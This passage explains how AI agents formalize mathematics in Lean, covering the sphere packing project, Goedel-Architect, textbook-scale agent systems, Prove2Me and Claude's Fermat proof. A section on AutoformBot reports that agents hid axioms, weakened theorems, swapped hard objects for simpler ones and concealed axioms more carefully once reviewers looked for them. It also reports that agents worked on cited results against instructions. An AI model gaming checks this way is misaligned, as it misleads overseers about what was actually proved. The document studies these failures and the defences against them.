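| Modular forms | Main identities proved |
| Zeros of a and b | Formula for a proved in a proposed change to the code |
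| Effect of the Fourier transform on a and b | No proof |
| The two inequalities | Groundwork laid; final proofs still to come |

The missing Fourier step is a good example of a detail that nobody notices on paper. Viazovska defined a and b as integrals along paths in the complex plane, and the exact path doesn't matter, because Cauchy's theorem allows one to bend it without changing the integral. Lean needs a definite path. Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem for rectangles, so the team built its paths from horizontal and vertical segments and extended the theorem to rectangles that go on for ever. (Contributors to PNT+ independently proved equivalent results, so AI provers aren't alone in duplicating work.)

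This choice helped with the zeros but made the Fourier step harder. To show that the Fourier transform leaves the function a unchanged, one substitutes −1/z for z, which turns a path from −1 to i into a path from 1 to i and so swaps two of the integrals that make up a. But the substitution bends straight segments into arcs, so the proof had to show that the arcs give the same integral as the rectangular path between the same points. Both paths start on the real line, where the functions aren't defined. The argument still works because the paths leave the line vertically, and the functions shrink to zero as z approaches the line in that direction.

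Volunteers worked around gaps like this in the usual way, by writing `sorry` in place of the missing proof. At a December 2025 workshop in Bologna (Monticone, 2025, in *Projects*), a group did this with one lemma so that they could prove the next. That evening, one participant, Tito Sacchi, reported he had already fixed some problems with the definitions they had written that day.

### Five days to finish dimension 8

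Gauss completed the proof in five days, according to Hariharan and colleagues, and the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Compression then reduced it to 60,000. Gauss used the Poincaré lemma, which provides antiderivatives on regions without holes, to prove that the awkward paths can be deformed into one another. It also proved a general theorem about modular forms that the blueprint included as a corollary, although the sphere packing theorem didn't need it.

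Math, Inc.'s announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, cites the human team's estimate that the work would have taken another six months with existing tools.

In *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), a chat thread opened on 23 February, the day of the announcement, Lean users asked Poiroux about human involvement. He said that Math, Inc. hadn't adjusted the blueprint this time or given any mathematical hints. People had asked Gauss to upgrade the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and correct a tactic for complex numbers. Poiroux had merged the result with the project's latest version himself, and said some bad merges were his fault.

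These answers suggest far less guidance than with the prime number theorem, but outsiders can't confirm them. Poiroux identified the exact version of the project that Gauss had started from but said he couldn't share any of the history after that. The human team hasn't been able to run its own test either. In late 2025 it designed one in which the organizers themselves would run AI systems on three tasks from the project, with the informal proofs and a time limit. The team postponed the test because only one company was interested and able to give access.

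The proof was easier to check than the account of how Gauss produced it. Before agreeing to a joint announcement, the human team made sure that nobody had changed the definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also made a cursory check for code that might make Lean accept an invalid proof. David Renshaw of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics inspected the code by hand and ran it through lean4checker, a tool that has Lean's kernel recheck compiled proofs. None of these checks required them to follow the 60,000 lines of mathematics.

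The human contribution was large even in these five days. Christopher Birkbeck, one of the maintainers, asked another AI tool to list the new definitions in Gauss's code. It found 161, and those he looked at were mostly trivial, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. He believed that people had written all the important definitions before Gauss began. This matters because the hardest thing to check in a formal proof is whether its definitions mean what they should.

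### Dimension 24 from the paper

Within days of her 2016 proof, Viazovska and four colleagues extended it to 24 dimensions, where the best packing comes from the Leech lattice. No human team had written a detailed Lean blueprint for this case. Poiroux said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that Math, Inc. gave Gauss "the paper, nothing else", and that Gauss turned it into around 120,000 lines of Lean. Math, Inc. says that this took two weeks and that Gauss searched the literature when necessary.

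Published line counts differ. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24. That figure is probably the total for both dimensions. The company puts that total at about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000.

| | Strong prime number theorem | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Human blueprint, revised during the work | Human blueprint, left unchanged | The published paper |
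| Mathematical guidance | Frequent | None, according to Poiroux | None, according to Poiroux |
| Time | About three weeks | Five days | Two weeks |
| Lean code | About 25,000 lines | From 20,000 to 80,000, then cut to 60,000 | About 120,000 lines |

It is tempting to read the table as a steady retreat of the human planner, but several things changed at once. Math, Inc. built a much more powerful version of Gauss between the first column and the second. By the time Gauss tackled dimension 24, a complete proof for dimension 8 already existed, with definitions of packings and a large stock of facts about modular forms. The two proofs use similar techniques, so Gauss probably had a good deal more than the paper to build on. Even so, nobody had cut the argument into small lemmas for it. (The next step, in which AI agents write and revise a plan of their own, has since produced larger results.)

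Neither the project's paper nor the company's announcement reports a mathematical error in Viazovska's papers. Scientific American says that Math, Inc.'s systems can find and correct minor errors in papers, but gives no example. The documented errors in these projects all come from the plans and the translation into Lean. They are the incorrect statements and misstated lemmas in the blueprint for the prime number theorem, and small slips such as those Sacchi fixed in Bologna.

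### Cleaning up after Gauss

On 26 February, three days after the announcement, a visitor pointed out that the project's main theorem still had `sorry` for its proof. Gauss's proof was in a separate proposed change, and the team wanted to clean it up before merging it.

Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to repair. Gauss also proved that 4 = 2 + 2 and reproved special cases of results in Mathlib. It often repeated the same pattern where a human would have extracted a reusable lemma. Its definition of the width of a cusp was less general than the one already in Mathlib.

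Most of its new definitions also lacked an API (a collection of basic lemmas, like the specs in the Liquid Tensor Experiment). Birkbeck joked that people mind unfolding every definition each time, even if an AI may not.

The earlier proof of the prime number theorem had similar problems. Renshaw ran a tool that tries to replace each step with something already in the library, and found a lemma that duplicated another and two that followed trivially from Mathlib. Filippo Nuccio searched Gauss's files and found none of Lean's usual devices for organizing mathematical concepts. Kim Morrison found that one file no longer compiled with the latest versions of Lean and PNT+, and argued that AI systems must be able to repair their own proofs after upgrades to take part in shared projects.

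Kontorovich gives a small example of how such duplication arises. He had Claude break up a textbook proof that √2 is irrational and state the steps in Lean. The finished proof was 140 lines long, but Mathlib already contained the theorem as `irrational_sqrt_two`, so a single citation would have been enough.

Compression removes some of this waste, but a program that keeps only what the final theorem needs can also remove lemmas people want. When Math, Inc. shortened the sphere packing code, it lost the general theorem about modular forms because the main theorem didn't depend on it. Birkbeck wanted it for Mathlib and said so in the chat, and Poiroux restored it within the hour.

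Hariharan and colleagues observe that producing the 80,000 lines was easier than cutting them to 60,000. That is a striking change from the earlier projects, where people struggled to get any proof at all past the kernel. The team still had to bring the code up to its own standards, and was holding weekly online sessions for volunteers who wanted to help. It was also trying to work out how closely Gauss's proof follows the blueprint, and expected to replace some parts. (Claude's much larger proof of Fermat's Last Theorem poses the same maintenance problem on a greater scale.)

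### A dispute over silence and credit

The sphere packing team had welcomed AI. Its members used Aristotle in autumn 2025, and Cameron Freer of MIT later submitted 36 changes written with Claude. The team had accepted 16 of them when it gave its account of the project. Math, Inc. got in touch around the same time and surprised everyone by filling 30 uses of `sorry`, including a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months. The company submitted some of these proofs and then stopped communicating.

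The team assumed that Math, Inc. had lost interest. On 21 January 2026, Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck gave a talk, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project*, on what they had achieved and the problems that remained. Eight days later Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, emailed Hariharan, by then a doctoral student in Pittsburgh, to suggest coffee. They met the next morning, and Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, but Han told him that the company's AI prover, Gauss, had already done so.

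"It was our project", Hariharan told Scientific American, adding that his team had put two years of work into it. They had intended part of the formalization to become a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux said that Math, Inc. was too small a team to improve Gauss and contribute to the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. By his account, the company then used dimension 8 as a test and was surprised to get a complete proof. He said that in its excitement it hadn't fully considered the consequences, that he understood why its silence might have looked deliberate, and that it would be more careful in future.

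Math, Inc. had a right to use the code, which had been public since June 2025, and at the Bologna workshop Hariharan and Viazovska had openly invited AI companies to take part. The harm came from the company's silence, because for two months volunteers kept working on a graph without knowing that the company was still interested in it, and nobody could set a part aside for the student. The team had protected a thesis before, keeping the whole repository private for more than a year partly for the sake of Hariharan's own master's project. Publishing a list of small, precisely stated lemmas lets strangers contribute, including one who might finish the whole project.

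Some Lean users had expected this. In September 2025 Rute remarked that Gauss had in some ways "scooped" the volunteers of PNT+, who were there partly to learn. He asked Buzzard how he would feel if the same thing happened to Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard answered that he would be "elated". Eleven months later it did happen, through Claude. Reactions may differ because people wanted different things from the projects. Hariharan and colleagues quote Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, who said that the correctness of Viazovska's theorem "was never in doubt". The participants wanted to understand her proof better and to build libraries for later work. On that view Gauss had supplied the part they needed least, although a finished proof does guarantee that the plan works.

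Both sides chose to keep working together, and the project's paper lists Poiroux among its seven authors. It appeared in April 2026 as *A Milestone in Formalization*, and the authors later retitled it *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The paper gives no reason for the change, and its abstract still calls the finished proof a significant milestone.

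## Systems in which AI agents write the lemmas themselves

Gauss had no human blueprint for dimension 24, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how it chose its lemmas. Several research groups have published designs for systems in which an AI model writes the lemmas and AI provers attempt them. The designs differ mainly in how they handle a lemma that turns out to be false, too hard or different from what was intended.

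### A plan that changes when a lemma fails

Goedel-Architect, developed mainly at Princeton University, takes a theorem stated in Lean and tries to prove it. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, describe a loop:

1. An AI model writes a blueprint as a single Lean file. Each lemma has a formal statement and a list of the other lemmas its proof may use. The instructions ask for lemmas so small that each needs at most one or two new ideas.
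2. AI provers attempt all the lemmas in parallel. A prover sees only its own lemma and the statements on that lemma's list.
3. If any lemma remains unproved, a model reads the provers' reports and rewrites the graph. Finished proofs carry over as long as their statements and dependencies stay the same. Then the provers try again, for up to 8 or 16 rounds.

In such a plan, the theorem about divisibility by 6 might look like this:

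```lean
@[blueprint
  (statement := /-- $n(n+1)(n+2)$ is divisible by $6$. -/)
  (proof := /-- Combine `div_by_two`, `div_by_three`
    and `no_common_factor`. -/)]
theorem div_by_six (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry_using [div_by_two, div_by_three, no_common_factor]
```

The `@[blueprint]` tag comes from LeanArchitect, the tool by Zhu and colleagues that found the discrepancies in the Carleson blueprint. LeanArchitect generates the LaTeX plan from the Lean code and finds the arrows by following every name that a statement or proof uses, including lemmas that a tactic applied automatically. An ordinary `sorry` uses no lemmas and would leave the node without arrows, so `sorry_using` lists the lemmas that the future proof should need. An AI planner can therefore keep the whole plan in one file that Lean can check for errors.

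The main theorem is also a node, so the provers try to derive it from the lemmas in the first round. If the lemmas don't imply the theorem, the planner soon has evidence of that.

A prover that gives up on a lemma must report whether the statement seems wrong or the proof seems too hard. It can also prove that the lemma is false. On one Putnam problem, the planner proposed that every non-decreasing integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function, n ↦ nᵏ. The prover gave a counterexample, the function that is always 0, which satisfies both conditions but isn't a power function because 1ᵏ = 1. In the next round the planner added the condition f(1) = 1.

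Another false lemma came from a convention in Mathlib, which lists a number's binary digits starting with the ones digit. Doubling a number therefore adds a 0 at the front of the list, so 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 10 is 0, 1, 0, 1. The planner had written the lemma as if the 0 went at the end. It corrected the lemma and replaced those that depended on it.

When a lemma is true but too hard, the prover suggests how to split it. One lemma stated that a polynomial X⁵ + … with five distinct integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget but left an outline. If the claim fails, the polynomial is X⁵ or X⁵ + aXᵏ, and each case has too few distinct integer roots:

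- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- X⁵ + aXᵏ with k ≥ 2 has 0 as a repeated root.
- X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- X⁵ + aX = X(X⁴ + a) has at most three.

The planner made a lemma of each case, and the provers finished them all in the next round.

The provers disproved at least one of the planner's lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems in one benchmark. A counterexample shows the planner what is wrong with a lemma, so this feedback was much better than in the experiment with Taylor's theorem, where GPT-5 Pro was told only which nodes Aristotle had failed to prove.

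A planner that can rewrite statements could make its task easier by weakening the main theorem. Goedel-Architect prevents this by comparing the theorem with its original text after every revision and rejecting any plan that changes it or declares an axiom.

### What the planning adds

Chung and colleagues ran the system on competition problems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model with public weights. For some problems, they gave the planner a proof in ordinary mathematical language that another AI model or pipeline had written.

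| Benchmark | Problems | Solved from the Lean statement alone | Solved in total, with informal proofs for some |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (school competitions) | 244 | 242 | 244 |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competitions) | 672 | 508 | 597 |
| Putnam 2025 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 | Not reported | 3 |

The last row is the cleanest test because that contest took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system, while solutions to most of the older problems have been public for years.

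On PutnamBench, the system solved 200 problems with the first version of its plan and 508 after about fifteen rounds of revision. The informal proofs mattered most on nine hard problems that the system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine when given a proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chung and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in working out the lemmas from the Lean statement alone, so a weaker model could often carry out a plan in Lean once a stronger one had supplied the idea.

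Many earlier systems split goals recursively. Hilbert, for example, divides a theorem into subgoals, divides any subgoal it can't prove, and continues to a fixed depth. If the first division was a mistake, the system can spend a lot of effort on subgoals that don't lead to a proof. Goedel-Architect can instead revise the entire graph after each round. With the same DeepSeek model, Hilbert's method solved 83.6% of MiniF2F and Goedel-Architect solved 99.2%. Giving Hilbert Goedel-Architect's prover raised its score only to 84.4%.

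This comparison favours revising the whole plan, but it has weaknesses. Hilbert scored 99.2% with the model it was built for, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the drop may come from moving it to another model. Chung and colleagues also report no score for Hilbert with DeepSeek on PutnamBench, whose problems are harder. A single agent with access to Lean but no separate blueprint solved 97.1% of MiniF2F in up to 32 attempts per problem. The benefit of planning is clearer on a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, where that agent solved 54.5% and Goedel-Architect solved 76% with fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

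Goedel-Architect's full run on PutnamBench cost $294, compared with roughly $163,000 for Hilbert. Most of the difference is probably due to model prices, since Hilbert's figure is for Gemini.

### A graduate textbook in one week

A competition problem needs one theorem and perhaps a few dozen lemmas, while a textbook has hundreds of theorems that share definitions, and many agents have to work on the same files. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 479 pages of textbooks on real and convex analysis into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. Mathlib already covers much of that subject, but a team led from Meta's research laboratory FAIR chose a book on algebraic combinatorics that is mostly outside Mathlib.

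Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, report that their agents stated and proved all 340 target definitions and theorems from a textbook of more than 500 pages. The Lean version has about 130,000 lines. The work took a week and about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5. The team estimates the cost at $100,000, or about $300 per target, although it had to guess how much it saved by reusing stored input. Without reuse, the cost would have been $430,000.

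The researchers first had one agent write all the statements and supervise a prover for each. This worked only for short papers and single chapters, because the supervising agent couldn't keep track of more. They then copied the way software companies organize programmers. "Sketcher" agents turned each chapter of the book into definitions and theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs, and provers filled in the proofs. One reviewer compared the changes with the book, and another checked the quality of the code. Maintainers dealt with problems that other agents had filed in a shared folder.

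Only about 3,500 of the agents produced a change that reached the shared code. Nearly half of all agents were reviewers, which weren't supposed to change the code, but much of the other agents' work was wasted. Restarts and technical failures cut off about 6,000 agents, which had used roughly half of the tokens. Another 4,700 reported that they couldn't continue until somebody fixed something else.

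One cause was the merge queue, where finished changes wait to join the shared code. The software tested and added changes one at a time. By the time a change reached the front, others had often altered the files it relied on, so its agent had to update it and queue again. Some agents eventually gave up and filed a problem report. This brought in maintainers, and their changes made the queue longer.

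Agents also proved results that nobody wanted. The book mentions Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings without proving it. Once an agent had stated it in Lean, the formula looked like any other theorem with a missing proof, and agents began to develop the theory needed to prove it, despite explicit instructions not to work on cited results. An AI planner can thus keep adding provable lemmas that don't help with any target.

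Definitions caused the most serious trouble. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition three times. Adding a shared definition to replace these temporarily brought the total to four. One of the originals stayed because 8,000 lines of code depended on it, and an agent proved it equivalent to the shared definition.

The agents did worse with the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation on tables of numbers whose rows never decrease. In each row, it swaps the number of k's with the number of (k+1)'s, leaving alone certain entries fixed by the neighbouring rows. With k = 1 and no fixed entries, it turns 1, 2, 2, 2 into 1, 1, 1, 2. The agents wrote two definitions for different parts of the book, and both were wrong. One ignored the fixed entries. The other changed the rightmost surplus 2s instead of the leftmost, which would turn 1, 2, 2, 2 into 1, 2, 1, 1, a row that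 decreases.

Provers proved lemmas that happened to be true for a wrong definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but didn't trace the problem back to the definition. The researchers paused the run several times and had separate agents write detailed reports on what was blocking the remaining targets.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) criticizes textbook projects, including this one, for measuring success mainly by whether the kernel accepts the code. Here, though, the reviewing agents also compared statements with the book, and the researchers checked some of the important ones by hand. Gloeckle and colleagues acknowledge that individual statements may still differ in meaning from the originals.

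### Twenty-six textbooks, none of them finished

Much of the same team then built AutoformBot, which keeps a graph of tasks and starts each task only after the tasks it depends on are finished. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran it on 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting library, ATLAS, has over 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 484,000 lines of Lean.

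The system formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 targets, or 71%, but didn't complete any book. It reached 175 of 177 targets in real analysis, much of which was already in Mathlib, but only 74 of 185 in a course on Lie groups. That course used a quarter of the computing. The researchers stopped work on a book when each further success took much more computing than the last.

The 71% includes any target whose own proof is complete, even if that proof uses another target that still contains `sorry`. In a blueprint, such a theorem would be light green, not dark green. The rules also allow agents to declare a result as an axiom if the book gives no proof of it.

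AutoformBot improves on the earlier system's merge queue by testing a batch of changes together and, if the test fails, repeatedly halving the batch to find the change that caused the failure. It also has an agent that studies each failed task and writes advice for the next attempt. In an experiment on notes by Richard Stanley with 39 targets, the full system reached 77% on a fixed budget. Removing the agent that studies failures lowered this to 57%. Without the planner that revises the task graph, the system initially did better for the same number of tokens but stopped improving at 64%.

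Some agents cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code, weakening theorems, or replacing a difficult object such as a manifold with a much simpler one. The simplified definition then affected every theorem that used it. A cruder trick would be to give a famous theorem's name to the statement `True`, which is trivial to prove. The instructions forbade these methods and reviewers looked for them, but agents then concealed axioms more carefully. The researchers added software that follows every dependency and flags suspicious patterns, such as a proof that merely returns one of its assumptions.

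Mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed the agents' version of Stanley's notes and found most of it sound. The last two theorems, about eigenvalues of a graph and counting walks on it, relied on two axioms that the agents had added. In one lemma, the agents assumed a formula they should have proved. But they also corrected a theorem by adding a missing condition. Without that condition, the theorem would imply that some positive integer power of (3 + 4i)/5, a complex number of absolute value 1, equals 1, which is false.

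### Prove2Me: statements first, proofs from anyone

These textbook systems run on one organization's computers, and their agents edit a shared set of files. Prove2Me, a platform created mainly at Columbia University, lets anyone's AI agent contribute to a proof. It stores each theorem separately, which avoids the merge queue (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026).

A contributor first submits a statement ending in `sorry`, with a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change the statement once the platform has accepted it. Anyone can then submit a proof, which must be a Lean file containing a theorem called `solution`. Because a Lean statement is a type, the platform can compare the type of `solution` with that of the stored statement and reject the file if they differ. The file must not contain `sorry` or a new axiom. To disprove a statement, a contributor submits a `solution`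 whose type is the statement's negation.

A proof may import other statements from the platform, even ones that nobody has proved. Chen and colleagues call this a proof sketch. For the theorem about 6 it could be:

```lean
import Theorems.Thm_div_by_two
import Theorems.Thm_div_by_three
import Theorems.Thm_no_common_factor

theorem solution (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h := Nat.Coprime.mul_dvd_of_dvd_of_dvd
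    no_common_factor (div_by_two n) (div_by_three n)
  exact h
```

The `sorry`s are in the imported files. The lemma statements in those files can never change, so the sketch remains valid, and the theorem is proved as soon as all the lemmas are. An agent can work on `div_by_three` without any information about the theorem that uses it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The central theorem is about strings of n bits, where two strings are neighbours if they differ in one position. If a set S contains more than half of the 2ⁿ strings, then some string in S has at least √n neighbours in S. Exactly half isn't enough, because the strings with an even number of 1s have no neighbours among themselves. The Lean version avoids the square root:

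```lean
∃ v ∈ S, n ≤ Hypercube.degreeIn n S v ^ 2
```

The sketch imports three main lemmas and a small one that connects them. They concern eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which a matrix A satisfies Av = λv for some nonzero vector v.

- A certain 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix, with 1 or −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- Cauchy's interlace theorem limits how far eigenvalues can move when one deletes rows and the matching columns. If one keeps only the strings in S, which are more than half, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
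- The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any string has. To see this, look at the largest entry of v in absolute value: multiplying by A replaces it with a sum of at most that many entries, none of which is larger.

Together they give a string with at least √n neighbours in S. During this mission, one agent imported a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, which another agent disproved because it lacked a boundary condition. The first agent then added a corrected lemma, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which completed that branch of the proof. The old sketch is still valid but unusable because one of its assumptions is false.

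Large projects on the platform are called missions. A mission has a goal, the definitions it needs and a list of milestones, which are the main lemmas from the source. The person in charge, the captain, can let an AI agent draft all of these but must confirm each statement, using a translation from Lean back into ordinary mathematics. Once a moderator has also reviewed the mission, agents can add any number of lemmas without human review. The milestones give them common statements to work towards, so they don't write incompatible versions of the same lemma.

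Contributors completed the Sensitivity Conjecture mission and several others between mid-June and the end of July 2026, including these four:

| Mission | Source | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion | Paper | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | Lecture notes | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* | Textbook | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
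| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* | Textbook | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The few hundred dollars in the table aren't directly comparable with the $100,000 for Meta's project, because the table lists the prices of monthly subscriptions, while the Meta figure is an estimate of what the same usage would cost at commercial rates. The missions also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues say that their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of the platform. By late August, DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) listed 186 open missions and named the platform as the infrastructure for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

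### Why the lemmas don't have to be trusted

Chen and colleagues justify leaving most lemmas unreviewed by arguing that people rely only on the kernel's acceptance of proofs of the audited statements. Suppose an agent derives a goal T from lemmas L₁ to Lₖ. The kernel has then checked

L₁ → L₂ → … → Lₖ → T.

If one of the lemmas is false, nobody will prove it, so the sketch will never lead to a full proof of T. If all of them are proved, combining their proofs with the sketch gives a proof of T that assumes none of them, so nobody needs to check whether the lemmas were natural or well described.

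For example, an agent could upload a lemma called `cauchy_interlacing` that states only that 1 + 1 = 2. It would be easy to prove but too weak for the step that depends on it. The same reasoning applies to a definition that an agent invents, provided the goal doesn't mention it. The combinatorics book uses the Bender–Knuth involution to prove that certain polynomials are symmetric. A wrong definition of the involution can block that proof, but it can't make Lean accept a false claim about the polynomials.

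A bad plan can still waste a lot of work. An agent might "reduce" the Sensitivity Conjecture to the same theorem in slightly different notation, and the platform would accept the sketch even though the problem was as hard as before. Agents could also add valid sketches for years to one of the open missions, the unsolved Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, without getting any closer to a proof. The number of accepted sketches is therefore a poor measure of progress.

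The argument works only if every lemma eventually gets a proof. It doesn't cover the two axioms that AutoformBot's agents added to Stanley's notes, because an AI chose those lemmas and nobody had to prove them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another system the argument doesn't cover, Theo, which splits a paper's proofs into lemmas but can take the earlier results those proofs rely on as axioms. People have to check those axioms, as they would the assumptions in Buzzard's project.

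Someone also has to check that the separately stored proofs fit together. Suppose one theorem states that 4 divides n(n+1)(n+2) for every n, and another states that 12 does. Both are false, but since 3 always divides the product, each follows from the other, and an agent could submit a valid sketch of each that uses the other as a lemma. A platform that treated a sketch as a finished proof would then declare both statements true. The rule that a theorem counts as proved only when its lemmas are proved prevents this, but the platform's software has to apply it correctly, because the kernel has checked the two files separately. Assembling all the proofs into one Lean project and checking the goal there removes this dependence on the platform's records, because Lean doesn't allow circular proofs and `#print axioms` would reveal any remaining `sorry`.

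The amount of reviewing this argument saves depends on the project. The Sensitivity Conjecture has a short statement and a long proof, so people don't need to review most of the Lean code. A textbook has no single goal, and its readers want every definition and theorem to match the book in meaning. For ATLAS, people would have to review 4,007 statements.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a milestone that differs from its source "contaminates everything above it". This seems to contradict their own argument, since a milestone is only a lemma on the way to the goal, and a wrong one can't make an audited goal false. But it can waste the work of agents who build on it, and it makes the formal proof a poor guide to the original. It can also mislead people who want the milestone for its own sake. Prove2Me keeps all its proved lemmas in a searchable library, with descriptions mostly written by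 AI agents. A mathematician who finds the fake `cauchy_interlacing` there and cites it based on its description is treating it as a top-level statement, even though nobody has audited it.

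## Claude's complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me without assuming any older results. The run started in the early hours of 7 August and ended at 10 pm, US Eastern time, on 17 August. The company announced the proof on 4 September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Until then, it was the only theorem on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100, a 20-year-old benchmark for proof assistants, that had no formal proof.

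### A failed start, then eleven days

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia helped create Prove2Me, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, come from these attempts.

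For the August run, the team built new software for the agents around Prove2Me's shared graph. Dozens of Claude agents wrote statements, checked one another's and proved them in parallel. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between the failed and successful attempts. Anthropic also credits the platform, but the software that ran the agents was new too, and nobody compared the two setups under controlled conditions.

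The results were:

- 29,511 theorems in the final tree, out of about 30,300 that the agents proved
- about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files
- about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without boilerplate
- about six billion output tokens, from an internal model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1

People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Anthropic says they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and at least one human reviewer commented on a finished part of the proof.

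The proof relied heavily on earlier human work. It builds on Mathlib, and the agents adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and from flt-regular, an older Lean project on a special case of the theorem. They also followed a 1995 survey in which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor explained Wiles's argument to other mathematicians. Nobody had divided that survey into Lean lemmas for them, whereas Tao had done this for his own paper.

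Anyone with a large enough computer can check the code, but Anthropic is the only source for how Claude produced it, including the eleven days it took, the number of tokens, the failed attempts and how rarely people stepped in. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic hasn't independently verified the mathematics in them. They are good evidence of what sorts of things happened during the run, but not of how often.

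### From the Frey curve to a contradiction

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p ≥ 5. As in Taylor's modern argument, this solution gives the Frey curve and its Galois representation, which consists of 2×2 matrices mod p. The older argument shows that this representation is irreducible, that the curve comes from a modular form, and that there must then be another modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, which is a contradiction.

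The proof of irreducibility uses Mazur's work from the 1970s, and the last step of the argument depends on it.

To see what it means for a curve to come from a modular form, take the much simpler curve y² + y = x³ − x². Modulo 2, four pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation. Four pairs also satisfy it modulo 3, and four modulo 5. Subtracting the number of solutions from the prime gives

2 − 4 = −2, 3 − 4 = −1, 5 − 4 = 1.

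Now multiply out the infinite product

q(1−q)²(1−q²)²(1−q³)² ⋯ × (1−q¹¹)²(1−q²²)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + ⋯

The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are −2, −1 and 1. The match continues for every prime except 11, where the curve becomes singular and the count needs a different interpretation. The product is a modular form, and a curve is called modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way.

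Every modular form has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries. The form above has level 11. For the Frey curve, the level is the product of the primes that divide abc, so it could be enormous.

Wiles proved that curves like the Frey curve are modular by starting with their points of order 3. There are only 48 invertible 2×2 matrices mod 3, so a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell applies: if the mod 3 representation is irreducible, it comes from a modular form. He then used the modularity lifting theorem, often written R = T. The ring R describes every permitted lift of the mod 3 representation to a more detailed one, and the ring T describes the lifts that come from modular forms. If the two rings are equal, every permitted lift is modular, including the curve's own.

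The argument at 3 doesn't work when the mod 3 representation isn't irreducible enough. Wiles handled this case by finding a second curve with the same points of order 5 as the first but better-behaved points of order 3. The argument at 3 shows that the second curve is modular. Their shared points of order 5 therefore come from a modular form, and lifting at 5 shows that the first curve is modular too. Mathematicians call this the 3–5 switch.

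The contradiction comes from Ribet's level-lowering theorem. Because the Frey curve is built from pth powers, the theorem lets us remove every odd prime from the level, so the curve's mod p representation must also come from a weight 2 cusp form of level 2. But the lowest level that has a weight 2 cusp form is 11, so neither the Frey curve nor the solution it was built from can exist.

### Mazur, Ribet and the others in restricted form

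The Imperial project plans to assume Mazur's theorem and other older results as stated in the literature. Claude's agents proved the deep theorems their argument relies on, but only in the cases it needs. From Mazur's work, for example, the proof needs the irreducibility of the Frey curve's representation, but not his full list of the possible groups of rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve.

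The definitions are narrower too. Claude's code defines "modular" and "semistable" for a particular equation, whereas mathematicians apply these words to the curve itself, which has many equations (replacing x with x + 1 gives another). According to the repository's documentation, none of its versions "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

The restricted versions don't weaken the final result, because the kernel has checked that they are enough to prove it. But a number theorist who wants Ribet's theorem for some other curve probably won't find it in the code.

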